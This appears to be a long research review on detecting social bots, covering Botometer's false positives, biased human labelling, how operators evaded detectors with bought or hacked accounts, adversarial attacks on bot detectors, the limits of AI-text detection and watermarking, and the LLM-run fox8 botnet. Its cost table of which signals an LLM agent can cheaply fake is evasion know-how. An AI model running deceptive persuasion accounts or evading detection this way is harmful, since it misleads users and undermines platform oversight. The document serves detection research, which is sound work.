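These bots were easy cases, since most did not hide what they were. The test did not directly measure how well deceptive accounts or hidden goals can be detected, but a classifier that misses self-declared bots seems unlikely to do better on bots that imitate people.

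### The accounts that studies had counted as bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser picked the accounts they tested. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) also looked up accounts of the kind that published research had counted as bots.

Gallwitz and Kreil first tested Botometer on accounts known to be human. In April 2018, it gave 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5, the most common threshold. In May 2019, it did so for only 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans between the two tests. Version 3, which recalibrated the scores, also came out in that period. If they are right about the training data, the AUC of 0.93 that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser obtained for US politicians in spring 2019 came partly from testing Botometer on accounts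 it had been trained on. Botometer flagged larger shares of other groups in May 2019, including 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa.

Next they repeated a study by Keller and Klinger, who had reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German political parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. Twenty months later, Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the followers of the same seven parties and applied the same threshold of 0.76. Of the 521,991 accounts that had ever tweeted, 51.8% scored above it. The share of bots is unlikely to have grown fivefold. The change of version may explain part of the jump, because recalibration had changed what a score of 0.76 meant.

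Gallwitz and Kreil then sorted the 270,572 flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which left 109 to inspect by hand. They read the tweets and conversations, looked for odd timing, and checked which apps the tweets had been posted from. They found no social bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted exactly once. One belonged to somebody who had asked Microsoft for help with an account in 2017. Others had been silent for years, reposted their owners' Facebook and Instagram updates, or carried automatic posts about progress in a mobile game.

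From this they concluded that the best estimate of the number of social bots among the followers was zero. That estimate is uncertain, because finding none in a sample of 109 is compatible with a true share of up to about 2.7%, or some 7,000 of the flagged accounts. They also didn't inspect any accounts that Botometer had cleared. But the sample leaves little doubt that nearly all the flags were wrong, so Botometer flagged about half of the real people in this population. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test, at the same threshold and in the same spring, implied a false positive rate of 2.5%. A false positive rate measured on one group of people can therefore be far too low for another.

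A second sample came from a study of vaccine tweets by Dunn and colleagues, who shared their list of 197,971 flagged accounts. All had tweeted about vaccines, so few were dormant. Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th account. Eleven had disappeared, and they judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be people or organisations with no sign of automation, among them a paediatrician in California, a medical student in Rwanda and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two accounts were on the list because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever that mentioned vaccinations. The other five accounts did use some automation, such as a Dutch feed of research jobs, but none had spread criticism of vaccines. Precision for automation was thus about 4%, and would have been only 12% even if all 11 missing accounts had been bots.

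Gallwitz and Kreil cite two other teams that checked accounts by hand and got similar results. One examined 500 accounts in a debate about masks and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29. The other checked 68 flagged accounts and found that 67 belonged to people.

### Counting bots with a tool that assumes a count

Researchers who wanted to know how many bots took part in a debate usually ran Botometer on all the accounts, chose a threshold and reported the share above it. Gallwitz and Kreil also made a theoretical objection to this method, which they call circular reasoning.

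Their argument starts from the rule that minimises a classifier's errors. Given an account with features x, the classifier should answer "bot" only if

P(bot) × P(x | bot) > (1 − P(bot)) × P(x | human)

P(bot) is the base rate. The rarer a researcher believes bots are, the stronger the evidence they should require from the features, and so the higher they should set the threshold. Every threshold therefore contains an assumption about P(bot), which is what the researcher is trying to measure. Among the German party followers, the same scores gave 67% bots at a threshold of 0.5 and 51.8% at a threshold of 0.76. The choice of threshold matters because a great many bots and humans have similar scores.

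This is right about counting flags. It does not follow that a classifier is useless for estimating prevalence, because the researcher can correct the count. The share of accounts that a detector flags, q, is r × b + f × (1 − b), and rearranging gives

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

If a detector flags 10% of accounts, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, then about 5.9% of the accounts are bots. This estimate needs no prior guess at the share of bots, but it is very sensitive to the false positive rate when bots are rare. If that rate is really 9%, the estimate falls to 1.2%. Researchers have to measure the rate by hand in the population under study, because a figure from elsewhere could be off by a factor of twenty, as it was for the party followers.

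In a 2018 study of who shares links on Twitter, Pew Research Center classified a subset of the accounts by hand and chose the Botometer threshold that made the fewest errors on that subset. This bases the threshold on evidence, but the result then depends on the judgement of the people who classified the accounts.

### What Botometer's developers answered

The developers, Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, first questioned the labels, suggesting that some of the German politicians' accounts might really be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rechecked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had flagged at 0.76 and found one possible case, a politician whose Facebook posts also went out automatically on Twitter. They accepted that version 4 performed better than the version they had tested.

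In their 2022 guide to Botometer, Yang and colleagues advised researchers to check a subset of its results by hand. In Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022), two of its developers, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, wrote that mistakes are inevitable wherever one draws the line between authentic and inauthentic accounts. They added that a single figure for all of Twitter means little to users, because discussions of cryptocurrency attract more bots than discussions of cats. Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour* reports that when Elon Musk's team used Botometer to estimate that 33% of visible accounts were false or spam, Yang said the figure "doesn't mean anything". Many published studies had counted every account above an arbitrary threshold as a bot. Botometer's developers and critics both reject this practice, despite their dispute.

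Yang and Menczer also co-wrote *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, the fullest response to Gallwitz and Kreil. In it, Cresci and colleagues object that the known humans were public figures, whose accounts are often run by media teams and don't resemble those of ordinary users. That is fair for Congress and the Nobel laureates, and Gallwitz and Kreil themselves say that hand-picked lists cannot show how reliable Botometer is in practice. But the objection does not apply to the 109 party followers or the 121 vaccine tweeters, who were mostly ordinary users.

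They also object to the labelling. Gallwitz and Kreil published no rubric, counted accounts that cross-post through apps as human, and were inconsistent about suspended accounts. Botometer's developers count any partly automated account as a bot, so some of these "errors" would be correct flags by their definition. This criticism is reasonable, and it would change some labels among the party followers, where cross-posters and players of mobile games were fairly common. But it does not explain most of the errors in the vaccine sample, in which 116 of 121 accounts showed no automation of any kind. The broad definition also creates a problem for the studies that relied on Botometer, because if a party's local branch is a bot for forwarding its Facebook posts, a count of bots is no longer a good measure of manipulation.

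Cresci and colleagues have a stronger case when they accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of attacking a straw man by calling social bot research as a whole "fundamentally flawed". Gallwitz and Kreil tested one tool, which scores accounts one at a time, and much of the later research looks for groups of accounts instead. Detection has also had successes. Platforms have removed accounts that researchers reported to them, and have independently removed others that studies had already identified. In 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned investors about stock manipulation on social media after earlier research on bots. Such cases show that some flags were right, but not how many were wrong.

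Gallwitz and Kreil's broadest claim, made in 2022, was that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot that posed as a person to manipulate opinion. That claim no longer holds up, because the campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues described in 2026 fit the description. A narrower version of Gallwitz and Kreil's criticism still holds. Flags from an account classifier are weak evidence about any one person, and the number of flags doesn't measure how many bots there are unless somebody has checked a sample from the same population.

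### Disagreement as evidence

Everyone in this dispute recommends checking by hand, so it matters how well people recognise bots. One problem is that people expect bots to be common. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), participants guessed on average that 31.9% of social media accounts were bots. After they sorted 20 profiles into bots and humans, without being told the answers, the average rose to 37.8%. The study had no control group, so part of the rise may come from asking the same question twice.

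The rule for minimising errors also applies to human judges. Someone who believes that 31.9% of accounts are bots should label an account a bot once its features are about twice as common among bots as among humans. If the true share is 5%, the features should be at least 19 times as common among bots. A labeller who overestimates the base rate will therefore label too many humans as bots, even if they judge every profile's features correctly. Yan and colleagues warn that detectors trained on human labels can inherit the annotators' biases.

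Political views can also bias people's judgments about which accounts are bots. Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021), in *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, showed 151 people 24 Twitter accounts and asked which were bots. They expected participants to suspect accounts with opposing views, particularly ambiguous ones. This held only for a subgroup who knew more about social bots or spent more time on social media. This is a problem because researchers might recruit such people as labellers. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021), where the work was done, participants mostly used bot-detection software to confirm an opinion they had already formed.

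Later studies had similar findings. Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz found that people are more inclined to attribute a message to a bot when it contradicts their political ideology. *Not our kind of crowd!*, which uses two US datasets, concludes that partisanship distorts both users' ability to identify bots and how they imagine them.

The same habit appears on Twitter itself. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, collected English-language replies containing the word "bot" from 2007 to 2022 and used a language model to pick out about nine million accusations. Up to 2016, the words accusers used most similarly to "bot" included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017, they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron". Of the 20 largest topics that drew accusations in 2021, 13 were political.

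Assenmacher and colleagues also compared accusations with Botometer scores, using 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called bots. From 2017 onwards, the number of people accusing an account was almost unrelated to its score (a rank correlation of 0.08, where 0 is no relation and 1 is perfect agreement). This is weak evidence on its own, because Botometer's scores are unreliable too. Twitter was better placed to judge. Yoel Roth, then its head of site integrity, had a program send him a daily sample of tweets in which one user dismissed another as a bot. He checked the accused accounts one by one for several weeks, looking for automation, fake identities and Russian manipulation, and found none.

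User accusations would therefore make very poor training labels. Biased labels are a greater danger for a detector of persuasion agents than they were for Botometer, because labellers must judge whether someone is pursuing a hidden goal, and they can easily mistake an argument they dislike for evidence of one. Hiding the content from labellers would reduce this bias, but the content is often most of the evidence they have.

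### Who pays for a wrong flag

Some kinds of people are wrongly flagged more often than others. Among the party followers, they were people who rarely used Twitter or used it mainly to repost things from elsewhere. An ethnographer in Kazemi (2020), *@tinysubversions Twitter archive*, suggests that Botometer's errors may come from technical people assuming that everyone uses technology as they do. Roth described other people who look like bots to fellow users. Twitter assigned many newcomers a handle made of a name and a string of digits. It could not produce handles in Chinese, Arabic or Hebrew script, so people from China and the Middle East often got handles that looked like gibberish. Some accounts that liked or posted hundreds of tweets a day belonged to housebound people.

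The harm from a wrong flag depends on how it is used. If a researcher deletes flagged accounts before studying a debate, the data loses real people's opinions, and those people never find out. A platform can instead ask an account's owner to prove they are human. According to Roth, Twitter's systems issued 5 to 10 million such challenges a week. If even 1% of them reached real people, that was 50,000 to 100,000 people every week. Most could presumably pass the test. A suspension is much worse, and so is a public accusation, which is hard to disprove.

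A challenge of this kind would do little against a persuasion agent whose operator answers it by hand, so a platform that wanted to stop such agents would be inclined to suspend accounts instead. The people most likely to resemble an agent are those who argue about politics often and patiently, such as campaign volunteers and activists. If the platform suspends one of them by mistake, that person loses an audience built over years, while an operator can replace a suspended account the same day.

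## How bot operators responded to detection

Many operators replaced the accounts they lost with similar ones, and still do. Others changed their accounts until they evaded detection, and one detection signal after another stopped working. Operators first used crude spam accounts, then accounts with fuller profiles and human-like habits. Later still, they used accounts run partly by people and accounts acquired with an existing history. These stages overlap, and the crude accounts never disappeared. Nearly all the evidence comes from Twitter and concerns automation, usually mixed with deception or coordination.

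### Repeated links and bought followers

Detectors caught Twitter's early spam accounts by counting duplicate tweets, links and followers. *Empirical Evaluation and New Design for Fighting Evolving Twitter Spammers*, by Yang, Harkreader and Gu, showed that these counts soon became unreliable. The researchers collected about 485,000 accounts and identified 2,060 spammers whose tweets linked to phishing or malware sites, so their labels show that an account was harmful, not that it was automated. When they rebuilt four published detectors, the best missed about a quarter of the spammers and the worst missed about 40%.

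The spammers that detectors missed had follower and tweet counts much like those of ordinary accounts. Yang and colleagues read this as evasion, but the pattern doesn't prove it, because a detector that relies on follower counts will miss spammers with many followers, however they got them. Better evidence is that eight websites sold followers, at $5 to $49 per thousand. The tweets also showed some effort at evasion. One spammer posted famous quotations between links to scam sites, and another kept rewording the same offer.

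In response, Yang and colleagues turned to signals that depend on other people. A spammer can choose whom to follow but can't make strangers follow back, and the strangers it follows seldom know one another. After they added such signals, their classifier caught 85% of the spammers.

### Accounts with a life of their own

That classifier did much worse on the bots studied in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017). One group consisted of almost 1,000 automated accounts that a marketing firm ran for a losing candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election. Each had a stolen photo, an invented biography and thousands of contacts, most of them genuine users. The accounts posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations, songs and YouTube videos, and tens of people tried to strike up conversations with them. But whenever the candidate posted a tweet, all the accounts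 retweeted it within minutes.

Cresci and colleagues called such accounts social spambots. They collected two more groups, one promoting a phone app and the other advertising products on Amazon, and checked how many accounts in each group Twitter had suspended. Twitter had suspended 99 of 100 bots that sent people scam links and nearly three quarters of a batch of bought followers, but fewer than 5% of the political retweeters and of the app promoters, and none of the 467 Amazon spammers. The scam-link bots were younger than most of the social spambots, so a lack of time doesn't explain why Twitter had suspended so few social spambots.

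People did little better. In Cresci and colleagues' experiment, judges recognised 91% of older bots and 24% of newer ones. They also correctly identified 92% of the human accounts. The 247 judges came from 42 countries, at least three of them judged each account, and the majority decided. The contrast between old and new bots is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers kept only judges who had done well on test questions, and the only bots in those questions were older ones. The judges also saw one account at a time, whereas the researchers had found the newer bots by comparing whole groups of timelines.

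For two of the groups, Cresci and colleagues also report how many bots each method caught:

| Method | Political retweeters caught | Amazon spammers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 8% | 51% |
| Classifier by Yang and colleagues | 17% | 41% |
| Botometer | 21% | 95% |
| Cresci and colleagues' own method, which compares accounts | 97% | 86% |

A full profile, a modest posting rate and a real following no longer indicated that an account was human. Yang and colleagues had added features on the assumption that spammers have to follow strangers at random, but the political retweeters already had an audience.

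Botometer caught 95% of one group of social spambots but missed four in five of another, so the results don't simply show that newer bots evade older tools. The leave-one-botnet-out tests showed that a detector can miss accounts because they differ from its training data, even when no one is trying to evade it. The marketing firm may have designed its accounts to get past detectors, or only to look respectable to voters.

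### Software for the habits, people for the words

Software could imitate a person's habits well before it could write like a person. *Social Bots* (Grimme, Preuss and colleagues, 2017) describes 30 Twitter accounts that the team built with the German television station Pro7. Software decided when each account posted, rested or followed somebody, but it couldn't yet write like a person, so people wrote the posts. The accounts gained about 1,350 followers in little more than a week. When the team revealed the experiment, some followers were amused and others were angry.

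Grimme and colleagues ran the 27 accounts that had stayed active through Botometer. The accounts scored between 0.37 and 0.60, with an average of 0.48, and the team concluded that the tool could not identify any of them as a bot. That conclusion depends on the threshold, since Botometer would have flagged 11 of the 27 at 0.5 and none at 0.76. As a group, the accounts scored clearly higher than about 1,200 accounts sampled from Twitter's traffic, but that difference doesn't help someone who has to judge a single account.

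Botometer also scored each kind of feature separately. The experimental accounts looked like ordinary German ones on timing, friendships and network, so these signals were no longer useful. The accounts stood out on language, possibly because they used so much slang to push a hashtag, and on their profiles, largely because they were only days old.

Grimme and colleagues wrote their program in less than two days and found opening thirty accounts by hand more tedious. They had people write the posts because they judged that software able to write credible ones would take far more effort than the rest of the system. Language models have since removed most of that effort.

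### Accounts with somebody else's history

New accounts look suspicious, but operators can use old ones. In *Characterizing Retweet Bots*, Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021) studied accounts known to have retweeted for pay. Another researcher, Golbeck, had posted 18 deliberately dull tweets from an account without followers and bought retweets for them. Three and a half years later, 862 of the retweeting accounts were still on Twitter. Elmas and colleagues added 5,332 suspended accounts that had retweeted the same customers. The labels show that the accounts were active for hire, but not necessarily that a program ran every one.

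Many of the 862 accounts seem to have belonged to ordinary people until somebody took them over. Thirty-three owners tweeted that they had been hacked, and one asked how to get rid of some 2,000 unwanted tweets. These accounts had convincing profiles because real people had filled them in. The suspended accounts look like fakes that somebody had stored for later use, since about 70% of them were created on four days in October 2013 and most became active only in 2015. Account age, which many detectors used, was therefore little help in identifying either group.

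Other common assumptions also failed when Elmas and colleagues compared the surviving bots with accounts that earlier researchers had labelled human:

| Measure | Retweet bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that ever posted more than 50 times in a day | 16% | 42% |
| Retweets made within a minute of the original post | 1.25% | 4% |
| Average share of an account's posts that are retweets | 91% | 34% |
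| Average gap between one retweet of a post and the next | 3.4 seconds | 1,469 seconds |

Two popular rules, that bots post too much and react too fast, would have flagged more humans than bots. The rule that bots follow many accounts and have few followers also did badly, because 57% of the suspended accounts had more followers than accounts they followed. The share of retweets separated bots from humans, but Elmas and colleagues warn that a rule based on it would flag thousands of real people, such as football fans who only repost their club. The gap between retweets worked best, but it measures coordination, and an investigator can only see it by looking at many accounts at once.

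All the bots came from particular sellers, and other sellers may work differently. The human accounts came from older datasets with the labelling problems already described. Better labels for whole accounts would not fix the problem with the hacked accounts, because the label "bot" was accurate for only about six months of each account's life. Almost all of the 862 did their retweeting between March and August 2017. People had run many of them before that, and most fell silent afterwards.

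An operator who doesn't want to hack accounts can buy them. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $14 for a Facebook account, $17 on X, $298 on Instagram and $755 on TikTok, though sellers may not get what they ask. Across all X listings that gave a follower count, the median was about 3,000 followers. The accounts that the researchers could trace mostly seemed to be used for scams and spam, not politics, but a political operator could buy from the same marketplaces.

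### When faking a signal pays

Yang and colleagues had already proposed a way to predict which signals would last. They defined the robustness of a signal as the cost of faking it minus the profit a spammer makes by getting through. In its simplest form, a signal keeps its value as long as

c > v

where c is the cost of faking the signal on one account and v is what that account is worth to its operator once it passes. They rated follower counts, tweet counts and every feature in their content category as weak. Account age was one of only four features they rated highly. The other three described an account's place in the network.

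One of these costs now has published prices. Most platforms text a code to anyone opening an account, and vendors with racks of SIM cards rent out phone numbers to receive it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from December 2025, introduced an index of what they charge. The average price was $0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for X, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Prices also vary by country, from $0.08 in Russia and $0.26 in the United States to $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID.

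When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If both vendors charge for failures, the cost of a working verification is the price divided by the success rate. At the average American price of $0.26, that is about $1.24 from the first vendor and $0.29 from the second.

Whether that is a lot depends on v. Fake followers have sold for as little as $12 per thousand, according to *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, so each account earns its owner 1.2 cents per sale. At that price, an account must be sold nine times to recover the ten-cent cost of a phone check on X, and a $17 account with a history must be sold 1,417 times. These figures are rough because the prices come from different years. In this trade, c is greater than v for nearly every signal beyond the most basic,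 which may be why fake followers remained so simple that a classifier could catch them with 19 easily obtained features.

A persuasion agent can spread the cost of one account over many conversations. Suppose an agent on X talks with 500 people before the platform removes it. The $17 account then adds 3.4 cents to the cost of each conversation, and the phone check adds a fiftieth of a cent. A sponsor who values a conversation at 10 cents would pay both. On TikTok, the $755 account would add about $1.50 per conversation, which might deter some sponsors. So a signal that stops a seller of fake followers may have no effect on an operator who needs only a few accounts and uses each one heavily.

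A platform can raise c, but operators will look for the cheapest way around it. Someone can verify a Facebook account with a Russian number and use it to argue about an American election, because other users never see the number. Japan's high prices therefore protect Japanese users of Facebook only a little. On Telegram and WhatsApp the number is visible, so a campaign aimed at one country needs numbers from that country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, while the Cambridge researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They think demand from influence operations is the likely cause of the increases. If so, operators were willing to pay more, and a rise of around ten cents is unlikely to have stopped them.

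### Attacks on detectors in the laboratory

Researchers have also tried to get ahead of operators by attacking detectors. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019) presented synthetic, "evolved" versions of existing bots, which escaped the detectors of the time and were meant to help improve them. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) used language models to reduce the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%, though detectors built on language models were more robust. Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, cut the accuracy of such language-model detectors by up to 48%. They then kept accuracy at about 86% under attack by combining several models and defences.

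On average the damage was smaller. Orenstein and Birman's *Poster* on the same work reports that accuracy fell from 90% to 72.5%, and that the combined defence brought it back to 86.2%. The defended system still flagged 13% of humans, so if one account in 200 were a bot, only about 3% of the accounts it flagged would be bots. The tests also used small models and accounts from twibot-2020, which the models may have seen in training. They measured whether a detector can recognise a known bot after someone has disguised it, but an agent that never behaved like the bots in the detector's training data wouldn't need a disguise.

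### Operators who don't bother

Some signals keep working because adapting takes work and many operators never do it. The best of the older detectors that Yang and colleagues rebuilt still caught about three quarters of the spammers, and Twitter removed nearly all the scam-link bots. By 2018, researchers had found more than 40,000 public repositories of bot code, so a newcomer could run someone else's program without knowing anything about detection. Even the campaigns using autonomous agents that Frenkel and colleagues reported in 2026 were crude.

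The cost argument predicts this carelessness. An operator who loses an account has to buy a new one and loses whatever audience the old one had. If the account had no audience and a replacement costs ten cents, spending a dollar to disguise it makes no sense. A platform that keeps catching careless operators still prevents a good deal of spam.

How reassuring this is depends on how people found the careless operators. Yang and colleagues recognised spammers by their links to known malicious sites, which a careful spammer would have avoided. Suspended accounts are by definition ones that got caught. The retweeters that Golbeck bought are better evidence, because nobody had to detect them first. Their sellers were careful enough to let accounts age for years, but thousands of the accounts had been registered in four days, and the sellers sent them all to the same tweet within seconds of each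 other. The sellers presumably fixed only what had been getting accounts suspended. But they sold openly to strangers, and a government's operators may be more careful.

Language models weaken the argument from carelessness in one respect. Lazy operators used to post the same sentence a thousand times because writing a thousand different ones was work, but a model produces different sentences without being asked. Other kinds of laziness remain, such as opening accounts in bulk or having them all act at once. An operator whose agent has spent months winning the trust of a few hundred people also has far more to lose than ten cents, which is a reason to be careful that a seller of retweets never had.

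The table below lists signals roughly from easiest to hardest for an LLM agent to fake. The entries for scripted bots are based mostly on the evidence above, while those for LLM agents are partly inference.

| Signal | Cost to fake for a scripted bot | Cost to fake for an LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, varied posts | High, because people had to write them | Close to nothing |
| Sensible replies to strangers | High, because a person had to step in | Low |
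| Human-like posting times and volume | Low | Low |
| Follower count | Low: $5 to $49 per thousand in the early 2010s | Low, and conversation may attract real followers |
| Verified phone number | $0.08 (Facebook) to $1.02 (WhatsApp) on average | The same price, but spread over many conversations |
| Account age and history | Years of waiting, or a median asking price of $14 (Facebook) to $755 (TikTok) | The same, though the agent can fill the waiting time with believable posts |
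| Ties to people who know one another | High, because strangers seldom follow back | Probably lower, since an agent can talk its way into a group |
| No sign of acting with other accounts | High for an amplifier, whose job is to act with others | Nothing for a lone agent; higher for a group that pushes one message |

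## Whether the text gives a language model away

A language model's posts may be fluent and varied but still differ from a person's in ways a program can measure. AI-text detectors look for those differences. Their results are evidence only about whether the writing was automated.

### How detectors and watermarks work

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and picks one, usually a likely one. People choose unlikely words more often. The simplest detectors therefore run a text through a language model, average the log-probabilities the model gives its tokens, and flag the text if the average is unusually high.

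Predictability alone is a crude signal, because people write stock phrases too. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a refinement called DetectGPT, which makes small changes to a text and checks how much each one lowers its probability. Machine text tends to be near a local peak in probability, so almost any small change makes it less likely. Another method, Binoculars, uses two related models. It compares how badly one model predicts the text with how badly the two predict each other, which corrects for texts on unusual subjects.

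These statistical tests need no training, but they do need a threshold set using human text of the right kind. Many also work best with access to the model that wrote the text. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, consider such access highly unlikely in practice.

Other detectors are classifiers, which developers make by training a small language model such as RoBERTa on thousands of texts labelled "human" or "machine" until it can tell them apart. The classifier can pick up any regularity in the examples. In tweets, that might be heavy use of emoji, since GPT-4o used far more of them than people did when Dawkins and colleagues asked it to write in a casual style. As with Botometer, a classifier trained on older machines may miss newer ones.

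Watermarking deliberately puts a trace into the text. In a scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret rule sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token, and the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the rule can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, an unmarked text of 200 tokens contains about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7, so a text with 130 almost certainly carries the mark. A 20-token post with the same proportion has 13, and about 13% of unmarked posts of that length would have at least that many.

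Watermarking has an advantage over the other methods because its false positive rate can be calculated in advance. But whoever runs the model has to add the watermark, and someone running a downloaded model can leave it out, as the operators that Frenkel and colleagues described could.

### The best any detector could do

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that the similarity of human and machine writing limits every detector. They measured the difference by total variation distance, or TV. To define it, take any set of texts, E, and compare the chance that a human text falls in E with the chance that a machine text does. TV is the largest gap that any choice of E can produce:

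TV = max over E of |P(human text in E) − P(machine text in E)|

It is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its recall can therefore exceed its false positive rate by TV at most. Drawing that ceiling for every false positive rate from 0 to 1 and taking the area underneath gives

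AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUC is 0.595 (0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005), not much better than guessing. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts could catch no more than 11% of machine texts. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved, and their estimates did fall from the smallest version of GPT-2 to the largest.

Chakraborty and colleagues accept this bound but point out that it applies to all the text the detector reads. Someone who suspects a Twitter account can usually read many of its posts. Unless human and machine writing are identical, the TV between collections of posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The number of posts needed rises with 1/TV², where TV is measured between single posts, so halving it means an investigator needs four times as many. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of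 AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), treats the two results as compatible for this reason.

A simple model shows how the gain works. Suppose a detector's scores for human and machine posts follow two bell curves of equal width. Averaging n independent scores leaves the distance between the curves unchanged but makes each narrower by a factor of √n. The AUC for n posts is then

AUC(n) = Φ(√n × Φ⁻¹(AUC(1)))

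where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. In this model a TV of 0.1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.57 for one post, and about 86 posts raise it to 0.95.

The theorem assumes an ideal detector that knows how probable each text is under both human and machine writing, and nobody has one for a model on an operator's own machine. It also assumes that one source wrote all the posts. That is false for a hacked account that still has years of its owner's tweets, and for a cyborg account whose operator takes over the difficult conversations. Posts by one author also resemble each other, so each new post adds less evidence than the formula assumes. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to dependent texts and found that detection then requires more texts.

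### The fox8 botnet

In 2023, ChatGPT's refusals often contained the words "as an AI language model", and some bots posted these refusals by accident. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. Among the rest, they noticed accounts that kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of these sites. Yang and Menczer named this group fox8, after one of the sites.

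Most of the accounts were over seven years old, and they had an average of 74 followers. They posted stolen selfies, talked about cryptocurrency, and followed and replied to each other. Of the 1,205 tweets that accidentally revealed machine writing, 81% were refusals to write something harmful or hateful. The evidence that the accounts were bots consists of shared links, which are a sign of coordination, and these accidental disclosures, which are a sign of machine writing. Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that ChatGPT had written everything the accounts posted.

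They first tried Botometer, which gave nearly all the accounts human-like scores, so its recall was close to zero. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and the accounts looked ordinary when examined one at a time.

AI-text detectors did only slightly better. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave near-zero probabilities of AI authorship even to the tweets that contained the refusals. OpenAI's own classifier officially required at least 1,000 characters, so Yang and Menczer joined each account's tweets into one text. Most of these texts also scored near zero, perhaps because a string of unrelated tweets doesn't resemble a document. When they submitted tweets one by one, the refusals scored high, but the other tweets' scores covered the full range.

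Averaging those single-tweet scores worked better. The 1,140 bots averaged 57.7 out of 100, and 1,140 human accounts from older datasets averaged 48.6. With the threshold at 52.7, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached 0.84.

If both groups followed bell curves, a threshold of 52.7 would catch about 97% of the bots but also flag about a third of the humans, because the humans' averages varied much more than the bots' (a standard deviation of 9.7 against 2.6). Those rates give an F1 of 0.84 when half the accounts are bots. Yang and Menczer chose the threshold that maximised F1 on these same accounts.

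Yang and Menczer then took a random sample of accounts active in May 2023. The method flagged 815 (41%) of the 1,986 that had written at least one English tweet of their own. They examined the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious, none of which they could definitely tie to a language model. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" both scored above 60, higher than the average fox8 bot.

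### Bots that imitate particular people

Part of the problem was that OpenAI's classifier had not been trained on social media posts by bots. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tried to make better training data by doing what a bot operator might do. They collected discussions from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages and chose users who had taken part in at least 15 threads.

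A language model read up to ten of each user's past conversations and wrote a short persona that included the topics the user liked and disliked. The researchers then picked a thread the user had joined and had a model write a reply at the same point, in the user's style and at about the same length. In half the conditions, the model also saw how the user had behaved in the five most similar earlier threads. The researchers replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks unless the user was known to type them. This produced 263,594 pairs of real and imitated messages.

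Trokhymovych and colleagues trained classifiers on some of the users and tested them on others. They also ran them on fox8, which no detector in the comparison had trained on. To score an account, they averaged the scores of its messages. The figures are AUCs:

| Detector | Single message, imitation data | Single message, fox8 | Whole account, fox8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars (no training) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
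| OSM-Det (trained on other data) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| New classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| New classifier based on mBERT | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

OSM-Det scored 0.999 on data like its own but only 0.62 on fox8, and account classifiers showed the same sharp drop on unfamiliar data. The new classifiers' performance also fell considerably between imitation data and real bots, but it recovered when they used more than one message.

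An AUC of 0.72 for one message corresponds to 0.583 on the bell curve. By the averaging formula, 20 independent messages should multiply that by √20, which gives 2.61, or an AUC of about 0.995. The measured AUC for 20 messages was about 0.97, which would take only about ten independent messages, so each real message was worth roughly half an independent one. The likely reason is that an author's habits carry over from post to post. If someone's ordinary style looks machine-written, another hundred of their posts will look machine-written too and won't correct the mistake.

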